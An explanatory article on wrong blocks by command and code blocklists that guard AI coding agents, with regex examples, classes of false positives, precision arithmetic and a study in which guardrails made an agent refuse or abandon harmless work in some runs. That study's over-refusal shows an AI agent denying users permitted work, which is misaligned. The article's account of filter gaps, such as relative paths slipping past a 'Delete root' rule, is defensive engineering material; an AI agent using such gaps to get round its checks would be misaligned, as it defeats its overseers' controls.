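# False positives in command and code blocklists

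## What a command filter is and how its mistakes are counted

A shell command is a line of text that tells a computer to run a program. A command filter checks each command before it runs, then allows it, blocks it or asks a person to decide. A code filter does the same kind of check on source code or file contents. Many of these filters use a blocklist (also called a denylist), which is a list of patterns, and block any command that matches one. An allowlist instead lists commands that may run without further checks.

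A blocklist can make two kinds of mistake. A false negative, or miss, occurs when a dangerous command runs because no pattern matches it. Every blocklist has some misses. A false positive, or wrong block, occurs when the filter stops a look-alike, which is a harmless command that resembles a dangerous one closely enough to match its pattern. Wrong blocks currently matter most for AI coding agents, in which a language model writes software and runs shell commands to search, build and test it.

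### The parts of a shell command

The following line contains most of what a filter has to deal with:

```
git commit -m "remove old logs" && git push origin main
```

`git` is the program, which keeps the history of a project's files. `commit` is a subcommand, which picks one of git's many jobs. `-m` is a flag (or option), a word with a leading hyphen that changes how the program works. This flag takes an argument, the message in quotes. In the second half of the line, `origin` and `main` are operands, the things the program acts on. Here they are a remote copy of the project and the branch to send there. The Open Group (2013), which publishes the POSIX standard for Unix-like systems, describes the same general layout for standard programs, with the name first, then options with any arguments they need, then operands.

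Single-letter flags can share a hyphen. Linuxtopia's *Program Argument Syntax Conventions* gives `-abc` as equivalent to `-a -b -c`, so `rm -rf` means `rm -r -f`. The program `rm` deletes files, `-r` extends the deletion to whole directories, and `-f` suppresses confirmation prompts and error messages, so `rm -rf` is a natural entry on a blocklist.

Under the current edition of the standard (The Open Group, 2024), the shell splits its input into words and operators, groups these into commands, replaces variables and similar placeholders with their values, and only then starts the program. Each word produced by the splitting is a token. The quotes in the example make `remove old logs` one token, so git receives a single message and the shell never looks for a program called `remove`. Single quotes keep every character between them literal, but double quotes leave a few characters, including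 `$`, active, so the shell still runs a command inside `"$(...)"` and puts its output into the text.

One line can hold several commands joined by operators. With `&&`, the second command runs only if the first succeeded, and with `||`, only if it failed. With a semicolon, the second runs after the first in either case. The pipe, `|`, feeds the output of the first command to the second as input. A filter's designer must therefore choose whether to test the whole line or its parts. According to its *Permission Rules*, the coding agent CodeBuddy splits the line at all four operators and tests each part; a blocking rule takes effect if any part matches, while an allowing rule needs every part to match.

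### From the agent's proposal to the shell

The language model inside a coding agent does not type into the shell. It proposes a command, and the software around it decides what to do with the proposal. In Claude Code, the coding agent made by the company Anthropic, a filter can take the form of a hook, a script that the software runs before an action and that can stop the action. In its reference documentation, Anthropic follows the command `rm -rf /tmp/build` through such a hook:

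1. The model proposes the command. Claude Code holds it back and raises an event called PreToolUse.
2. Claude Code compares the type of action with the hook's matcher, which here selects shell commands (the tool's name is Bash, after a common shell).
3. An optional condition, `Bash(rm *)`, narrows the selection to commands that begin with `rm`. Had the model proposed `npm test`, the process would end here and the script would never start.
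4. The script receives the proposal as structured text, takes out the command and searches it for `rm -rf`. It finds the string and prints the decision "deny" with a reason.
5. Claude Code cancels the action and shows the model the reason. The shell never receives the command.

If the command had been `rm file.txt`, the script would have found nothing and ended without output. When the script outputs nothing, the command still has to pass the agent's ordinary permission rules.

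Anthropic presents the script as a guard against destructive commands, but the command in the example targets a directory called `build` under `/tmp`, the place for temporary files. That directory most likely holds compiled output that a developer can delete and regenerate at will. If it does, blocking the command is a false positive.

A hook usually returns one of three decisions. "Allow" lets the command run without a prompt, although blocking rules elsewhere in the settings still apply. "Deny" blocks it. "Ask" prompts the user to accept or refuse it. A fourth decision, "defer", holds the command for programs that run the agent without a terminal. A simpler script can use exit codes instead. According to Anthropic's guide to hooks, 0 means no objection and 2 means block. If several hooks return different decisions, the most restrictive one applies.

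The permission rules that users write in Claude Code's settings follow a similar order. According to Anthropic, the software checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first match. A deny rule for `aws *`, which covers every command of Amazon's cloud tool, therefore blocks the harmless listing command `aws s3 ls` even if the user has allowed that exact command. This order is sensible for safety, but it means that a single over-broad deny rule can block a command that every other rule would pass, and adding an exception to the allowlist does not fix this.

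### Three kinds of blocklist entry

The simplest entry is a substring. For example, the entry `rm -rf` blocks any command that contains those six characters in a row. The script in Anthropic's walkthrough works this way.

A prefix or wildcard entry specifies how a command begins and allows anything after that, usually with an asterisk for "any text". In Claude Code's rules, `ls *` matches `ls` with or without arguments but not `lsof`, which is a different program. Removing the space gives `ls*`, which matches both programs. An entry tied to the beginning of a command does not match the same letters later in the command, but it does match every use of the program it names, so `rm *` blocks the deletion of a single scratch file along with every other `rm` command.

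The third kind is the regular expression, or regex, a compact notation for a set of strings. Ordinary letters in a regex stand for themselves, and a few symbols have special meanings.

| Sign | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| `\b` | The edge of a word, where a letter, digit or underscore meets anything else or the end of the text | `\brm\b` matches in `sudo rm a.txt` but not in `npm run format` |
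| `\s+` | One or more spaces, tabs or line breaks | `rm\s+-r` matches `rm -r` with one space or five |
| `.*` | Any run of characters, including none | `rm.*build` matches `rm -r old/build` |
| `^` | The start of the text | `^rm` matches `rm a.txt` but not `sudo rm a.txt` |
| `[rf]` | One character, either r or f | `-[rf]` matches `-r` and `-f` |

The plus sign means "one or more of what comes just before", so `^rm\s+-[rf]+` describes a text that starts with `rm`, then some space, then a hyphen and at least one r or f. It matches both `rm -rf build` and `rm -fr build`, which a substring entry cannot do. A regex search usually succeeds if the pattern occurs anywhere in the text, which catches many beginners by surprise. Anthropic's reference gives the example of `Edit.*`, which someone might write for a tool called Edit but which also matches NotebookEdit. To match only the whole text, a pattern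 has to begin with `^` and finish with `$`, which marks the end of the text.

### Characters and effects

All three kinds of entry test characters, which only partly determine the harm a command does on a given machine. In one project, `rm -rf build` removes files that the next compilation will recreate. In another, where somebody keeps the only copy of a design in a folder called `build`, the same command destroys a month of work. The command `git commit -m "stop calling rm -rf in deploy"` contains `rm -rf` but deletes nothing, because the shell passes the quoted words to git as a message.

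Some of the missing facts are not in the text of the command, which is nearly all a blocklist has. The shell fills in a variable such as `$DIR` after the filter has read the command, and a relative path like `build` means a different folder in each directory. A hook can recover a little of this because Claude Code also gives it the current directory, but a script that only searches for `rm -rf` doesn't use that information. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a filter that uses a language model and is meant to judge the real-world impact of an action, not just "the surface text of the invocation".

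### Counting the mistakes

Any filter that either stops a command or lets it run has four possible outcomes. The counts below are invented and cover 1,000 commands, 50 of them dangerous.

| | Filter stops it | Filter lets it run | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous command | 45 (correct block) | 5 (false negative) | 50 |
| Harmless command | 19 (false positive) | 931 (correct pass) | 950 |
| Total | 64 | 936 | 1,000 |

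Three rates follow from the table:

- Recall is the share of dangerous commands that the filter stops: 45 / 50 = 90%.
- The false positive rate is the share of harmless commands that the filter stops: 19 / 950 = 2%.
- Precision is the share of stopped commands that were dangerous: 45 / 64, or about 70%.

Anthropic's account of auto mode uses "false positive rate" in the same sense but reports a false negative rate instead of recall. Recall and the false negative rate always add up to 100%, so the filter in the table has a false negative rate of 10%.

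People easily confuse the false positive rate with precision because both describe wrong blocks, but the two divide by different totals. The same filter can block 2% of harmless commands while 30% of its blocks are mistakes. Precision also depends on how common dangerous commands are, so it can fall even if the filter doesn't change. A log that records only blocked commands fills only the first column of the table, which is enough to calculate precision but not the other two rates.

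"Ask" doesn't fit neatly into a two-column table. If a user is present and accepts the command, the question only interrupts them. If nobody can answer, the question has the same effect as a block. For example, in a session that cannot show a prompt, Claude Code refuses the command unless a hook allows it. An evaluator should therefore count questions as a separate category when a person is present and as blocks when nobody is.

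### Why coding agents made the matter pressing

A person whose command is wrongly blocked knows what the command was for and can usually work around the block quickly. Coding agents run more commands, and it is less likely that anyone is watching.

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar et al., 2026) collected almost 18,000 real coding-agent sessions from open-source developers. The agents took 2 million actions, more than 45% of them shell commands, or about 50 commands per session. At the 2% false positive rate in the invented table, a filter would wrongly block about one command in an average session. The developers all chose to publish their session logs, so they are early adopters and other users may work differently, but only the order of magnitude matters for designing a filter.

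Users supervise coding agents less than they used to. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users of Claude Code let it run without approving each action in roughly 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. The median stretch of uninterrupted work is still only about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1% of stretches grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 within a few months. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that, later in the year, a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission prompts switched off entirely. These are a vendor's figures about its own product, and Anthropic uses the second document to argue for a feature that replaces the prompts. But Baumann and colleagues also found little intervention, with users interrupting the agent in only 4.5% of turns.

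Claude Code still calls hooks before every action, whether or not the action needs permission. When a hook blocks a command, the model receives the reason and has to choose whether to rephrase the command, try another approach or give up. It often recovers. Anthropic says that a wrong block by the model-based filter in auto mode typically leads to one retry. But after three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, that filter hands the decision to a person. If the run is unattended, it ends the process instead, so three consecutive wrong blocks are enough to stop an overnight job.

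## Recognising how harmless commands and code get caught

Harmless commands and code that get blocked fall into six classes, according to why the pattern matches. Each class needs a different fix. For example, a change that stops a filter from blocking `terraform plan` does not stop it from blocking a commit message that contains `rm -rf`. Maintainers therefore have to identify the class of a false positive before editing the pattern.

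The blocked command alone rarely settles this, because the cause lies in the few characters that matched. On Linux, the search program `grep` prints exactly those characters when it gets the option `-o`:

```
echo 'docker build --rm -f Dockerfile .' | grep -oE '\brm\s+-[rf]'
```

The output is `rm -f`. The docker command builds a software image and deletes none of the user's files. The `rm` comes from the end of docker's `--rm` flag, and `-f` is a separate flag that names the build file.

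If `grep` prints nothing, the pattern did not cause the block. *7 Common Hook Mistakes*, a list for people who write hooks for Claude Code, describes another cause, a syntax error in the hook script. Bash then returns exit code 2, which Claude Code treats as a block. The broken hook therefore stops every action it covers, and changing the blocklist will not help.

Most of the patterns below come from published hooks and guides, and the invented ones are marked. The harmless commands and code are also invented unless a named source reported them. Anyone can confirm a match by running the pattern against an invented command, but invented examples don't show how often the problem occurs in practice.

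### The pattern sits inside a longer word

A filter that rejects any command containing the letters `rm` blocks `terraform plan`, which previews changes to a company's servers without making them, because `terraform` ends in `rm`. It also blocks `npm run format`, which tidies the layout of source code, because `format` contains `rm`.

Longer patterns have the same fault if either end is open. A common constructed pattern for "download a script and run it at once" is `curl.*\|\s*sh`, which looks for `curl`, then any text, then a pipe into the shell `sh`. Consider this command:

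```
curl -L https://example.com/tool.tar.gz | shasum -a 256
```

The filter matches the text from `curl` to the `sh` in `shasum`. `shasum` computes a checksum, a short number that changes if anyone alters the file, and users compare it with the number the publisher gives. A filter meant to stop tampered downloads from running has therefore blocked a check for them.

koda_core's *bash_safety.rs*, the part of a code library that classifies an AI agent's shell commands, has this fault in a published filter. One of its entries is the fixed string `| sh`, which also matches a pipe into `shasum` or into `shuf`, a program that shuffles lines. The consequence is milder than a block, because the library sorts such commands into a group that always needs confirmation from the user.

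File names and source code are more prone to accidental matches than commands are, because programmers constantly invent new names. Claude Tips' *Block Edits to Sensitive Files with Hooks* uses the wildcard `*lock.json` to protect `package-lock.json`, which records the exact versions of a project's components. The wildcard also matches `block.json`, the standard name for the file that describes a content block in WordPress, the website software. An agent working on a WordPress plugin could not edit one of the plugin's main files.

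*Security Guidance Hook* documents a code filter that checks each edit for fixed strings, including `eval(`, `pickle` and `new Function`. In Python and JavaScript, `eval(` runs a string as code. `pickle` is a Python module that can run hidden code when it loads a file from an untrusted source. *How to Add Custom Command Validation Patterns*, a guide for another set of hooks, offers regexes for databases and servers. Some of these regexes block and others only warn. The table shows the results of testing entries from both documents against constructed text.

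| Pattern | Harmless text | Characters at fault |
|---|---|---|
| `eval(` | `retrieval(query)` | `eval(` at the end of `retrieval(` |
| `pickle` | `pickleball_courts = []` | `pickle` at the start of `pickleball` |
| `new Function` | `new FunctionTable()` | `new Function` |
| `docker\s+rm\s+.*-f.*` | `docker rm my-frontend` | `-f` in `my-frontend` |
| `kubectl\s+delete\s+.*prod.*` | `kubectl delete pod bug-reproducer` | `prod` in `reproducer` |
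| `ALTER\s+TABLE.*DROP.*` (ignoring case) | `ALTER TABLE orders ADD COLUMN dropoff_time` | `drop` in `dropoff_time` |

The docker entry is meant to catch `docker rm -f`, which removes a container even while it is running. The table's command has no `-f` flag, but its container's name contains `-f`. The last entry, one of the guide's warnings, is meant to flag removing a column, but the command adds one.

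This class is the easiest to recognise because the word continues beyond the match, or beyond the part of the match that carries the meaning. A letter, digit or underscore comes directly before or after that text. In `my-frontend`, for example, `-f` has a letter on both sides.

Filters for offensive language blocked harmless words that happened to contain a banned string long before there were filters for coding agents. This is called the Scunthorpe problem, after an English town whose name contains an obscenity. In 1996 the internet provider AOL rejected residents who tried to register with their correct address. Command filters are more exposed to the problem in one respect, because old Unix programs have such short names. Two-letter names such as `rm` and `dd` appear by chance in many longer words.

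### The word boundary is not a shell boundary

The usual fix is `\b`, which matches the edge of a word. *7 Common Hook Mistakes* warns against searching for `rm` alone and recommends `\brm\s+-[rf]`, which requires a word edge, `rm`, some space, a hyphen and then r or f. Its example of a false positive is a directory called `soft-hold-enrollment`, which it wrongly describes as containing "rm". The only r in the name is followed by an o, so a search for `rm` wouldn't match it. The advice still has merit, because `terraform plan` and `npm run format` do contain "rm" and the recommended regex doesn't match either of them.

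But the regex still wrongly blocks other commands. It matches `rm -f` in `docker build --rm -f Dockerfile .`, as shown above, and `rm -r` in `git rm -r --cached dir`. With `--cached`, git stops tracking the directory but leaves its files on the disk, which is the normal way to keep generated files out of a project's future commits.

The two examples match for slightly different reasons. The shell treats `--rm` as one token, but a regex doesn't count the hyphen as part of a word, so `\b` finds a boundary in the middle of the token. In the git command, `rm` is a separate token, but it comes second and names a subcommand of git, the program being run.

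Dots, slashes and colons create the same false edges as hyphens. `dd` copies raw data and can overwrite an entire disk, so a filter's author might write `\bdd\b` for it (a constructed pattern). It matches in this search through a project's source code:

```
grep -rn "yyyy-MM-dd" src/
```

The pattern `\bdd\b`, meant to block the `dd` command, also matches the day in a quoted date format such as `"yyyy-MM-dd"`, one of the most common strings in business software. The `\b` at each end prevents matches in `add` and `middle`, but not here, because the hyphen and the quotation mark both create word boundaries next to `dd`.

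Regexes count an underscore as part of a word but not a hyphen, so `\brm\b` matches in the file name `rm-old-logs.sh` but not in `rm_old_logs.sh`. Two projects that differ only in how they name their scripts can therefore get different results from the same filter, which makes reports of wrong blocks hard to reproduce without the exact command.

A false positive belongs to this class if the token containing the match is longer than the match (`--rm`), or if a different program comes before it (`git rm`). In both cases the word boundary works as intended, but the pattern matches something other than the blocked command. Comparing whole tokens, as koda_core does for `rm`, avoids both.

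### The pattern ends before the part that decides

*How to Add Custom Command Validation Patterns* contains the regex `rm\s+-rf\s+\/` with the comment "Delete root". The root, written `/`, is the top directory of a Unix system, and deleting it destroys everything on the machine. The final backslash only marks the slash as part of the pattern in JavaScript. The guide correctly says that the regex matches `rm -rf /`, but the regex also matches other text.

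The regex for the rule labelled "Delete root" has no end anchor, so it matches `rm -rf /` whatever follows the slash. Every absolute path starts with a slash, so the rule also blocks `rm -rf /tmp/build`, which deletes only a temporary folder. If the agent first changes to `/tmp` and then runs `rm -rf build`, it deletes the same folder without a match, because the rule only distinguishes absolute paths from relative ones.

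OrchestKit's *Dangerous Command Blocker*, another published hook, lists `rm -rf /`, `rm -rf ~`, `chmod -R 777 /` and `dd if=/dev/zero of=/dev/`. No working command ends in `of=/dev/`, so at least the last entry must match as the start of a longer command. It is meant to catch commands that overwrite a disk with zeros, but it would also match `dd if=/dev/zero of=/dev/null bs=1M count=1000`, a quick speed test that writes to `/dev/null`, which discards everything sent to it.

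#### Protected files

Anthropic's hook guide for Claude Code includes a complete file guard script that blocks an edit if the file's path contains `.env`, `package-lock.json` or `.git/`. A file named `.env` usually holds passwords and access keys. Projects often keep a second file next to it, `.env.example`, which lists the names of the settings without their values so that a new developer knows what to fill in. Its path also contains `.env`, so the script blocks edits to it and returns the message "Blocked: .env.example matches protected pattern '.env'".

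Some of that breadth is useful, because `.env` also matches `.env.local` and `.env.production`, which often do hold secrets. But it also blocks `.envrc`, a file of shell settings that may or may not hold any, and `app.environment.ts`, which is ordinary source code. The entry `.git/` ends in a slash, so it doesn't block `.github/` or `.gitignore`.

The string does more damage when a hook applies it to commands as well as paths. *Hooks Reference*, the documentation of another set of hooks, describes one that blocks any shell command containing `.env`. Programs written for Node.js read their settings from an object called `process.env`, so the hook stops a search such as this:

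```
grep -rn "process.env" src/
```

The model receives a message that `.env` files are protected and cannot be read, although the command would search only the source code in `src/`. If the agent runs the same search with its built-in Grep tool, the hook allows it, because for Grep it checks the path and the file filter but not the search text. A developer who doesn't know how the hook works could easily mistake this inconsistency for a random fault.

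#### Flags and redirections

The text after the match can also be a flag or the rest of a flag. Claude Code Catalog, a collection of ready-made configurations, blocks `git\s+push\s+--force`, which overwrites the remote copy of a branch whatever it contains. The regex also matches the first part of `git push --force-with-lease`, which refuses to overwrite the branch if somebody else has added work in the meantime. This variant is safer but not harmless, because it still rewrites history. Some teams will want to block it too, but they should do so deliberately.

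A clearer case is `git clean -fdn`. `git clean -fd` deletes untracked files, but adding `n` makes it a dry run that only lists them. koda_core's check for `git clean -f` looks for an f anywhere in a group of single-letter flags, so it also matches `-fdn`. The library's tests include the dry run as `-nd`, which passes the check because it has no f.

Many commands end in `2> /dev/null`, which discards error messages. koda_core's list contains the string `> /dev/`, meant to catch commands that write directly to a device, and a comment beside it notes that a later step exempts `/dev/null`. But the program checks for the string first and immediately classifies any command containing it as destructive, so it never reaches the exemption. The string doesn't occur in `2>/dev/null`, which has no space, so a plain `grep` search with that ending runs automatically, while the same search written with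 the space needs the user's confirmation.

In source code, whether a call is harmful often depends on an argument. *Security Guidance Hook* lists `yaml.load(`, a Python call that can run code hidden in a settings file. This pattern also matches `yaml.load(f, Loader=yaml.SafeLoader)`, even though the second argument restricts the call to plain data.

#### Patterns that reach into the next command

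A pattern can also be open in the middle. The published regex `git\s+push\s+.*--force.*` allows any text between the two halves, including an operator that starts a new command. It matches the whole of this line:

```
git push origin main && npm install --force
```

The `--force` belongs to npm, which installs packages, while git performs an ordinary push. The guide warns about forced pushes rather than blocking them, so the result here is only a mistaken warning, but the same construction appears in its blocking entries for docker and kubectl. A filter that splits the line at its operators before testing, as CodeBuddy does for its permission rules, would avoid this mistake.

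The test for all of these patterns is to consider what could follow the last character they specify. If a different ending would make a disastrous command routine, the pattern stops too early. A `.*` anywhere in a pattern needs the same check.

### The same name has another meaning

`model.eval()` is one of the most common lines in machine-learning code. In PyTorch, a library for building neural networks, it switches a network from training to evaluation, which turns off some random behaviour needed only in training. It doesn't take or run any text, but a filter that searches for `eval(` matches it and flags it as code that executes a string.

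`model.eval()` and `retrieval(query)` both contain `eval(`, but the pattern `\beval\(` matches only the first. The dot in `model.eval()` creates a word boundary before `eval`, while `retrieval` has no boundary there. The match is still a false positive, because this `eval` is a method of the model and not the built-in function.

In JavaScript, the ambiguous word is `exec`. `child_process.exec("ls")` runs a shell command, while `regex.exec(text)` searches text for a pattern. *Security Guidance Hook* lists the bare string `exec(`, so it flags both as command injection, the vulnerability in which an outsider's input ends up in a shell command. React Doctor, a code checker for projects that use the React web library, has a rule for the same vulnerability but explicitly excludes method calls like `regex.exec(...)` and `store.query.exec(...)`.

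A dot before `exec(` doesn't show that a call is harmless, because `child_process.exec(` has one too. React Doctor's rule lists that call and its usual abbreviation, `cp.exec`, separately, and reports a call only if its arguments include something that looks like outside input. To distinguish these calls well, a filter needs the definition of the name before the dot, which may not be in the text of a single edit.

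Filters that use these names respond to a match in quite different ways. *Security Guidance Hook*, a port of a hook written by David Dworken at Anthropic, blocks the first edit that matches a rule in a given file. It allows later ones for the rest of the session because the model has already seen the warning. Anthropic's *Catch security issues as Claude writes code* describes the company's current plugin, which also looks for `eval(` and `pickle`, among other examples. This plugin checks the edit after the agent has made it, adds a warning to the model's context and never blocks. Under the definitions used here, `model.eval()` is a false positive of the ported hook but only a mistaken warning from the plugin.

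Shell commands have the problem mostly with single-letter flags, whose meaning each program sets for itself. `python -c "..."` runs the quoted text as a program, and koda_core marks it as destructive. It looks for `-c` anywhere after `python`, however. The constructed command below would match as well:

```
python train.py -c config.yaml
```

In this line `-c` comes after the name of a script, so Python passes it to the script, which would typically use it to find its configuration file. koda_core had already split the command into tokens correctly, but a check can have the right tokens and the right program and still mistake the script's flag for Python's.

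Fragments of shell syntax can be ambiguous too. A fork bomb, a tiny program that copies itself until the machine stops responding, usually starts by defining a function. koda_core therefore lists `() {`, the characters that open a function's body, but they also open the body of any other function, such as `greet() { echo hello; }`.

A look-alike belongs to this class if the matched characters form a complete name and the documentation of the surrounding program or library shows that the name has a different meaning there. Which look-alikes are common depends on the project. A team that trains neural networks will run into `.eval(` every day and may never write `.exec(`, while the reverse is likely for a team that builds websites.

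### The dangerous text is only mentioned

The pattern `rm -rf` matches the commit message in `git commit -m "Stop using rm -rf"`, but git only stores that text. The commit itself probably removes uses of `rm -rf`, which the filter is meant to block.

*security_reminder_hook.py* (wcvessels, 2026) provides first-hand evidence that false positives occur in real work. It is a corrected version of the code filter from Anthropic's plugin. The original flagged the word "pickle" in ordinary prose, and the correction limits that rule to Python files. The original check did not distinguish programs from documents, so text from a cookery site or a manual about data formats could also trigger it.

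koda_core's source code records a similar case. According to the comment at the top of the file, an earlier design gave a false alarm for `grep "cargo publish" .`, which looks for the phrase "cargo publish" in the current directory. Typed as a command, `cargo publish` uploads a package written in the programming language Rust to a public registry, and that is hard to take back. As an argument to `grep`, it is a search term.

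Blocking a search is perhaps the most awkward form of this mistake, because careful developers search for dangerous code before removing it. Anthropic's hook guide includes a script that blocks any command containing `drop table`, the database instruction that deletes a table and its contents. An agent asked to check whether a project drops any tables might search for the phrase with `grep -rn "drop table" migrations/`, and the script would block the search with the message "Blocked: dropping tables is not allowed".

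Other harmless mentions occur in:

- a comment in source code, such as `# never pass shell=True here`, which matches the entry `shell=True` in *Security Guidance Hook*
- documentation that warns its readers about a command
- the text of an issue or a code review that the agent posts from the command line
- the filter itself, together with its tests.

Anyone who maintains a filter with an agent's help will soon see it block work on its own tests. Suppose a hook blocks every command containing `rm -rf`, and the developer asks the agent to add a test for it. If the agent writes the test file with a shell command, that command contains the whole file, including the string `rm -rf`, so the hook blocks it.

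*Security Guidance Hook* acknowledges false positives on text that merely contains `eval(`. According to its documentation, parsing the code would avoid them, but matching fixed strings is faster, works in every programming language and produces mistakes that are "easy to dismiss". That is a fair argument for a filter that blocks once and then lets the code through, but a much weaker one for a filter like OrchestKit's, which has no override and leaves the user to run the blocked command by hand outside Claude Code.

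Quotation marks suggest that a command is only being mentioned, but they aren't a reliable sign. `bash -c "rm -rf build"` runs the quoted command, and `ssh server "rm -rf build"` runs it on another machine. Whether the quoted text runs depends on the program that receives it. `git commit -m`, `echo` and `grep` store, print or search for the text, whereas `bash -c`, `ssh` and `eval` pass it to a shell to run. If the command starts with one of the first three, the match is probably only a mention.

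### The dangerous command is doing ordinary work

In the remaining class of false positives, the pattern matches the kind of command it was written to catch, but that particular command is harmless. For example, Claude Code Catalog blocks `rm\s+-rf`, which matches `rm -rf node_modules`. This command deletes a whole directory, but the directory holds downloaded packages that one command can download again. Developers routinely delete it when an installation goes wrong.

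Installers do much the same. One Identity, a company that sells software for controlling administrators' access, describes a customer's application that needed to run the following line with full administrator rights:

```
sh -c sh /tmp/installer/GetOSVersion.sh; EC=$?; rm -rf /tmp/installer; exit $EC
```

The line is meant to get the operating system version, record whether that worked, delete the installer's temporary directory and report the result. Any blocklist entry for `rm -rf` matches it, and so does the regex labelled "Delete root", because of the slash in `/tmp`. The problem in the support case came from an allowlist that failed to recognise the long line, but the example shows that routine cleanup can contain the dangerous-looking combination of administrator rights, `rm -rf` and an absolute path.

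The list of such commands is long:

- `git reset --hard` throws away changes that nobody has saved in the project's history. After a failed experiment, that is what the developer wants.
- `curl` piped into `sh` runs a script straight from the internet. The Rust project gives such a line as its standard installation instruction.
- `chmod` changes who may read, change or run a file. With `+x` it makes a script executable.

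koda_core asks for confirmation of every `chmod`. Anthropic's instructions for installing a hook include the step `chmod +x .claude/hooks/protect-files.sh`, so an agent that followed them under koda_core's rules would have to stop and ask before it could install a safety check.

Blocks in this class are less obviously wrong. Everyone can agree that `terraform plan` doesn't delete files, but whether deleting `node_modules` is harmless depends on the project and to some extent on taste. *How to Add Custom Command Validation Patterns* suggests a warning for this command on developers' machines, with the comment "Can break local dev". That is true for a developer who has edited a package in place or has no internet connection. Two reasonable people could label the same blocked command differently and so calculate different false positive rates from the same log.

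In this class of false positive, every matched token means what the pattern's author took it to mean, and the command does what the author feared, but to something nobody will miss. Recognising such a case requires a fact from outside the command, such as whether git has a copy of the file or whether a build recreates the folder.

### One pattern, several classes

A single pattern can cause several classes of false positives, and narrowing it removes only some of them. The table compares three patterns for `rm`: the plain search, the regex recommended in *7 Common Hook Mistakes* and the "Delete root" regex. None of the commands in the table deletes anything of value, as long as `/tmp/build` holds only compiled output.

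| Harmless command | `rm` | `\brm\s+-[rf]` | `rm\s+-rf\s+\/` |
|---|---|---|---|
| `terraform plan` | match | no match | no match |
| `docker build --rm -f Dockerfile .` | match | match | no match |
| `git rm -r --cached dir` | match | match | no match |
| `git commit -m "Stop using rm -rf"` | match | match | no match |
| `rm -rf node_modules` | match | match | no match |
| `rm -rf /tmp/build` | match | match | match |
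| `grep -rn "rm -rf /" docs/` | match | match | match |

The recommended regex unblocks only one of the seven commands. The commands were picked to illustrate the classes, so this result can't be generalised to daily work, where words like `format` and `terraform` may well be the most frequent cause of false positives. The "Delete root" regex unblocks five, largely because it matches far fewer deletions of any kind, so it will also miss more dangerous ones.

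The filter's two remaining matches both contain `rm -rf /` but need different fixes. For `rm -rf /tmp/build`, the filter has to read the rest of the path. For the search in `docs/`, it would have to take into account that the program is `grep`, because the slash there is the whole path and reading further would not help.

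## Setting how many wrong blocks are acceptable

Narrowing a pattern usually reduces wrong blocks but misses more dangerous commands, as with the three `rm` patterns. A filter's author should decide how many wrong blocks are acceptable before writing any rules, because afterwards they may be tempted to accept whatever rate the rules produce. Even a false positive rate of 1% can make nearly every block a mistake, because harmless commands far outnumber dangerous ones.

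### From false positive rate to precision

Precision depends on three numbers: the recall r, the false positive rate f, and the share b of all commands that are dangerous, known as the base rate. Out of N commands, bN are dangerous, and the filter stops rbN of them. The other (1 − b)N are harmless, and it stops f(1 − b)N of those. Dividing the correct blocks by all blocks removes N and leaves:

```
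precision = r × b / (r × b + f × (1 − b))
```

Suppose an agent runs 10,000 commands, 5 of them dangerous, under a filter with a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 1%. On average the filter stops 4.75 dangerous commands and about 100 of the 9,995 harmless ones. Its precision is 4.75 / 104.7, or about 4.5%. For half the blocks to be right, the filter could stop only 4.75 harmless commands, which is a false positive rate of about 1 in 2,100.

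Most people expect a filter with those rates to have much higher precision, because they overlook how rare dangerous commands are. This mistake is called the base-rate fallacy. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) applied it to software that watches computer logs for signs of a break-in. He assumed a small site with a million log records a day and two break-ins, each leaving about ten records. If the software flagged all of those records and raised a false alarm on 1 in 100,000 of the others, about two thirds of its alarms would be genuine. If it raised a false alarm on 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be genuine.

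A higher detection rate does little to raise precision. In Axelsson's example, a fall in the detection rate from 100% to 70% lowers the share of alarms that are genuine only from 66% to 58%. In the example of 10,000 commands, perfect recall would raise precision from 4.5% to 4.8%. The false positive rate affects precision much more, as the next table shows for the same 10,000 commands and a recall of 95%.

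| False positive rate | Wrong blocks | Precision | Tasks of 40 commands with a wrong block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 4.5% | 33% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 32% | 3.9% |
| 1 in 2,100 | 4.8 | 50% | 1.9% |
| 0.01% | 1 | 83% | 0.4% |

The base rate is the hardest of the three numbers to obtain. If 5 commands in 10,000 are dangerous, a random sample of 1,000 logged commands has about a 61% chance of containing none. Axelsson called his base rates subjective, and anyone writing a command filter will usually have to work with a range too. Halving the base rate in the example nearly halves the precision, to 2.3%.

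### A target per task

The last column of the table uses the formula 1 − (1 − f)^n, where f is the rate of wrong blocks per command and n is the number of commands in a task. At a rate of 1%, the chance that all 40 commands pass is 0.99^40, or 67%, so a third of tasks have at least one wrong block. Anthropic reports a rate of 0.4% for the model-based filter in Claude Code's auto mode, which by the same formula would affect 15% of such tasks.

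The formula assumes that errors are independent, but they often aren't. An agent that needs `git rm -r --cached` may rephrase the command twice and hit the same pattern all three times, while an agent on another task never uses the command. With independent errors at 1%, any three given harmless commands in a row would all be blocked only one time in a million. Clustering reduces the share of tasks affected but makes long runs of blocks much more likely.

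If at most 1 task in 20 should have a wrong block, the whole filter's false positive rate must not exceed 1 − 0.95^(1/40), which is about 0.13%, or 1 in 780. If 30 patterns contribute equally to that rate, each may wrongly block about 1 harmless command in 23,000. Even a filter that meets this target has a precision of only 27% at the assumed base rate, so an author who cares about both the false positive rate and precision needs a separate target for each.

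### What a refusal costs beyond the retry

An agent often recovers from a wrong block with one retry, but it may also give up on work it could still have done. Dai and Wang (2026) measured this kind of loss in *AGENTGUARD*. They began with 642 documented failures of coding agents on 382 tasks. From 461 of these failures they derived 15 guardrails, such as a rule against weakening a failing test unless the task calls for it. They then ran Claude Code with Claude Haiku 4.5 on 100 tasks they had not used to derive the guardrails, three times each with the guardrails and three times without. Each task mixed legitimate work with one step designed to provoke bad behaviour, such as an unsafe request or a reference to a missing file. Three reviewers judged all 600 runs.

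| Outcome | Without guardrails (300 runs) | With guardrails (300 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal behaviour, such as an unsafe command or an unrequested change | 207 (69.0%) | 80 (26.7%) |
| Harmless work refused, skipped or abandoned | 0 | 58 (19.3%) |
| All feasible harmless work completed | 147 (49.0%) | 126 (42.0%) |
| Whole task handled correctly | 65 (21.7%) | 105 (35.0%) |

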